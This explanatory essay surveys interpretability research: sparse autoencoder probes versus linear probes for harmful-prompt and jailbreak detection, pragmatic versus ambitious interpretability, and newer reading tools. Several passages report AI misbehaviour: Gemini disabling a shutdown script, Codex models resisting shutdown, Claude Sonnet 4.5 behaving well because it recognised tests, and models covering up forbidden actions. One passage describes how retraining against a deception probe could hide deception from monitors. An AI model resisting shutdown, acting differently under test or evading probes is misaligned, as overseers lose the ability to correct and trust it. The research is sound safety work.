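A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and an offset. A dictionary of 131,000 latents for the same layer has about 940 million weights.

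In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether using a dictionary improves probes. The probes had to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including those with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

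Probes built from a few SAE latents did worse on the new prompts than an ordinary linear probe. The researchers had expected them to do better, because they should pick up the main concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. Accuracy was measured as the chance that a probe scores a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. No single latent could fully separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they still did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

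The dictionary had also lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score on the new prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. This loss does not fully explain why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones.

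In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. To measure what a practitioner would gain from SAE probes, they chose the best performer on validation data for each task, both from five ordinary methods alone and from those five plus SAE probes. With plenty of training data, the SAE probe was the best performer on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average accuracy on the final test.

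They then made the tasks harder, since an SAE's ready-made concepts might help more when the data are poor:

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | 2 to 1,024 | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
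| Changed test text, such as another language | 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

These results are for Gemma 2 9B, and the main ones also held for Llama 3.1 8B. The study is not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

Other groups have mostly found similar results. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behavior. Anthropic's researchers found SAE probes slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when the probes used each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues saw similar gains in some tasks, but the gains were not consistent when they compared SAE probes with a stronger ordinary probe that also reads the whole prompt. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising SAE results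 had repeatedly misled them until they looked hard for a better baseline.

For a concept that researchers can already name and illustrate, the evidence gives little reason to pay for a dictionary.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

A linear probe needs labeled examples, so researchers can't train one for a problem they don't suspect. A dictionary can suggest what to look for. In the harmful-intent study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's success.

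A dictionary may not be necessary even for this. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their data by reading the texts that scored highest on an ordinary linear probe. But that method requires someone to choose a concept and train the probe first.

Nanda makes the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's work. In the team's experience, SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler tools work better when researchers know which concept they want to detect or change. SAEs have helped researchers discover, for example, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. They also helped auditors find a hidden objective.

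A dictionary used to find problems doesn't have to be complete. If it contains one latent that leads investigators to a problem, they can collect examples and train a probe for that problem. Gaps in the dictionary reduce the number of problems they find but don't make the findings wrong.

### Why two leading teams changed course

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that a Google DeepMind team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI, measures progress on concrete tasks and tries the simplest methods first.

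Most of the reasons it gives are not about cost:

- The team was "disappointed by the amount of progress" that the ambitious program had made.
- Models now show behaviors worth studying directly, such as recognizing when they are being tested.
- Most existing methods struggle with long chains of reasoning and with models that act as agents.
- Dictionaries still have significant errors, which show no sign of disappearing.
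- Models often compensate when researchers disable one component, which makes experiments hard to interpret.

The team considers the usefulness of the new approach its strongest argument.

The team sees no sign that methods for building interpretable models will become cheap enough for frontier models. It reduced its work on SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment. Smith and colleagues had already suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs, even at some loss of quality.

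The post also describes an investigation in which cost influenced the choice of method. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in an environment where it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Methods that use a model's internals were expensive to apply to a model of that size, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini always complied. The researchers needed no dictionary or attribution graph to reach this explanation. It may not cover every model, since some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt.

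Another example does use internals, but very few of them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, it found no misaligned behavior, partly because the model recognized the tests. Researchers recorded activations on one prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activations:

h′ = h − c × (h<sub>test</sub> − h<sub>real</sub>)

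Here h is the original activation and c sets the strength of the change. With this adjustment, Sonnet misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Google DeepMind reports that SAEs did no better than this single pair of prompts. It also notes that the subtracted direction could contain something related to misalignment, in which case the adjustment itself might cause some of the misbehavior. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened here.

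In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that models are too messy for researchers to understand them well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. If he is right, a larger budget would not necessarily make those guarantees feasible.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued a complete account of the model. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, May 2023) described solving superposition as the foundation for later work, including work on scaling. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) said that over the past year the team had shifted substantially toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

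Lindsey gives two reasons why interpretability work is urgent. First, developers can learn less about newer models by reading their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. Second, models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs to investigate what caused such incidents. These reasons are unrelated to the cost of dictionaries, but they favor tools that can answer a specific question soon.

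The team has also begun to describe models at different levels of abstraction, which can make the reading much shorter.

### Reading a whole turn at once

An ordinary SAE describes every token separately. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token answer has 50,000 latent activations to read, many of them about grammar or particular words. In June 2026, Anthropic described turn-averaged SAEs, which train on the average activation over one complete message from the user or the model. If x₁ to x<sub>T</sub> are the activations on its T tokens, the SAE receives

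x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x<sub>T</sub>) / T.

With 100 active latents, the analyst now has 100 activations to read for the whole answer.

The researchers trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the right answer is 88). The strongest latents in the ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, but the strongest in the turn-averaged SAE concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. An analyst looking for mistakes would probably find the second set more useful.

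Averaging over a turn loses detail. Given only the active latents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95% of the time with the ordinary one. Ordinary latents often identify specific words, which makes a message easy to recognize. But when Sonnet judged which set of latents described a message more completely, it chose the turn-averaged set 77% of the time.

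The average also doesn't show where in a message something happened. A feature active on one token out of 500 contributes only 0.2% as much to the average as it did to that token, so the SAE could easily miss it. This matters if features related to deception are active on only a few tokens. Analysts could use the turn-averaged SAE to choose suspicious messages and then read those token by token, but they would overlook any message whose average didn't show the problem.

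The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method from 2026, reads out concepts at intermediate layers without a dictionary. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later result would change if each number in an earlier activation changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one linear map per layer, which converts an activation into tokens. For the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, an analyst would hope to see "Texas" at a middle layer.

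Such a map between two streams that are each 8,192 numbers wide has 67 million weights, about one four-thousandth as many as the earlier dictionary with 16 million latents. But an average can misrepresent a computation that depends on context, and a list of tokens poorly expresses a concept that no single token names. The list also doesn't show which components produced the concept.

The averaging also introduces noise because the Jacobians at some positions in the text are unreliable. Anthropic's October 2026 update describes an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group and then combines the maps using learned weights. These weights mostly discard groups that give poor results. The J++ lens showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, and it still uses one map per layer.

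### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAE scaling laws, answered DeepMind's post four days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that researchers often cannot tell from a model's behavior why it did something, for instance whether it is scheming. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but a debugger that shows the program's full state may reveal mistakes the programmer didn't know to look for.

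Gao also argues that a method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning when the technology changes in future models, and that researchers who understand why it works have a better chance of knowing when it will fail. Amodei warns in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a model might seek power or deceive people without any outward sign, and that developers would find this much harder to detect if they did not know why the model acts as it does.

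Using a targeted tool can also make it less reliable. A reader of Gao's post pointed out that optimizing a model against a warning signal favors changes that hide what the signal detects. Suppose a developer retrains a model until a deception probe no longer reacts. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now represent deception in a way the probe misses. A fuller account of the model might show the developer what went wrong and how to fix it.

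Gao does not claim that full understanding is close. Every current method scores zero on the strictest existing tests, but methods have improved substantially on weaker ones. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple behavior contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In OpenAI's sparse models, circuits for behaviors of roughly similar complexity need about half a dozen channels and neurons, and researchers can often understand them in a day. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI trained those models to be interpretable. Gao hopes that fully understanding one small model would reveal recurring patterns that make each later model easier to study.

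Another reader objected that no person can keep all the detail of a large AI system in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model, which is as hard as enumerative safety. If researchers accept strong evidence instead, the ambitious program becomes more like the pragmatic one.

The objection is a convincing reason not to promise certainty, but deeper understanding can still be valuable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if researchers judge every project by whether it beats simple baselines on a metric, work that mainly improves understanding may be abandoned. Google DeepMind agrees that part of the field should keep pursuing basic questions, and presents full reverse-engineering as one bet among several. More people still worked on reverse-engineering than on pragmatic interpretability in 2025. *Shallow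 Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time workers for the former, on its *Reverse engineering* page, and 30 to 60 for the latter.
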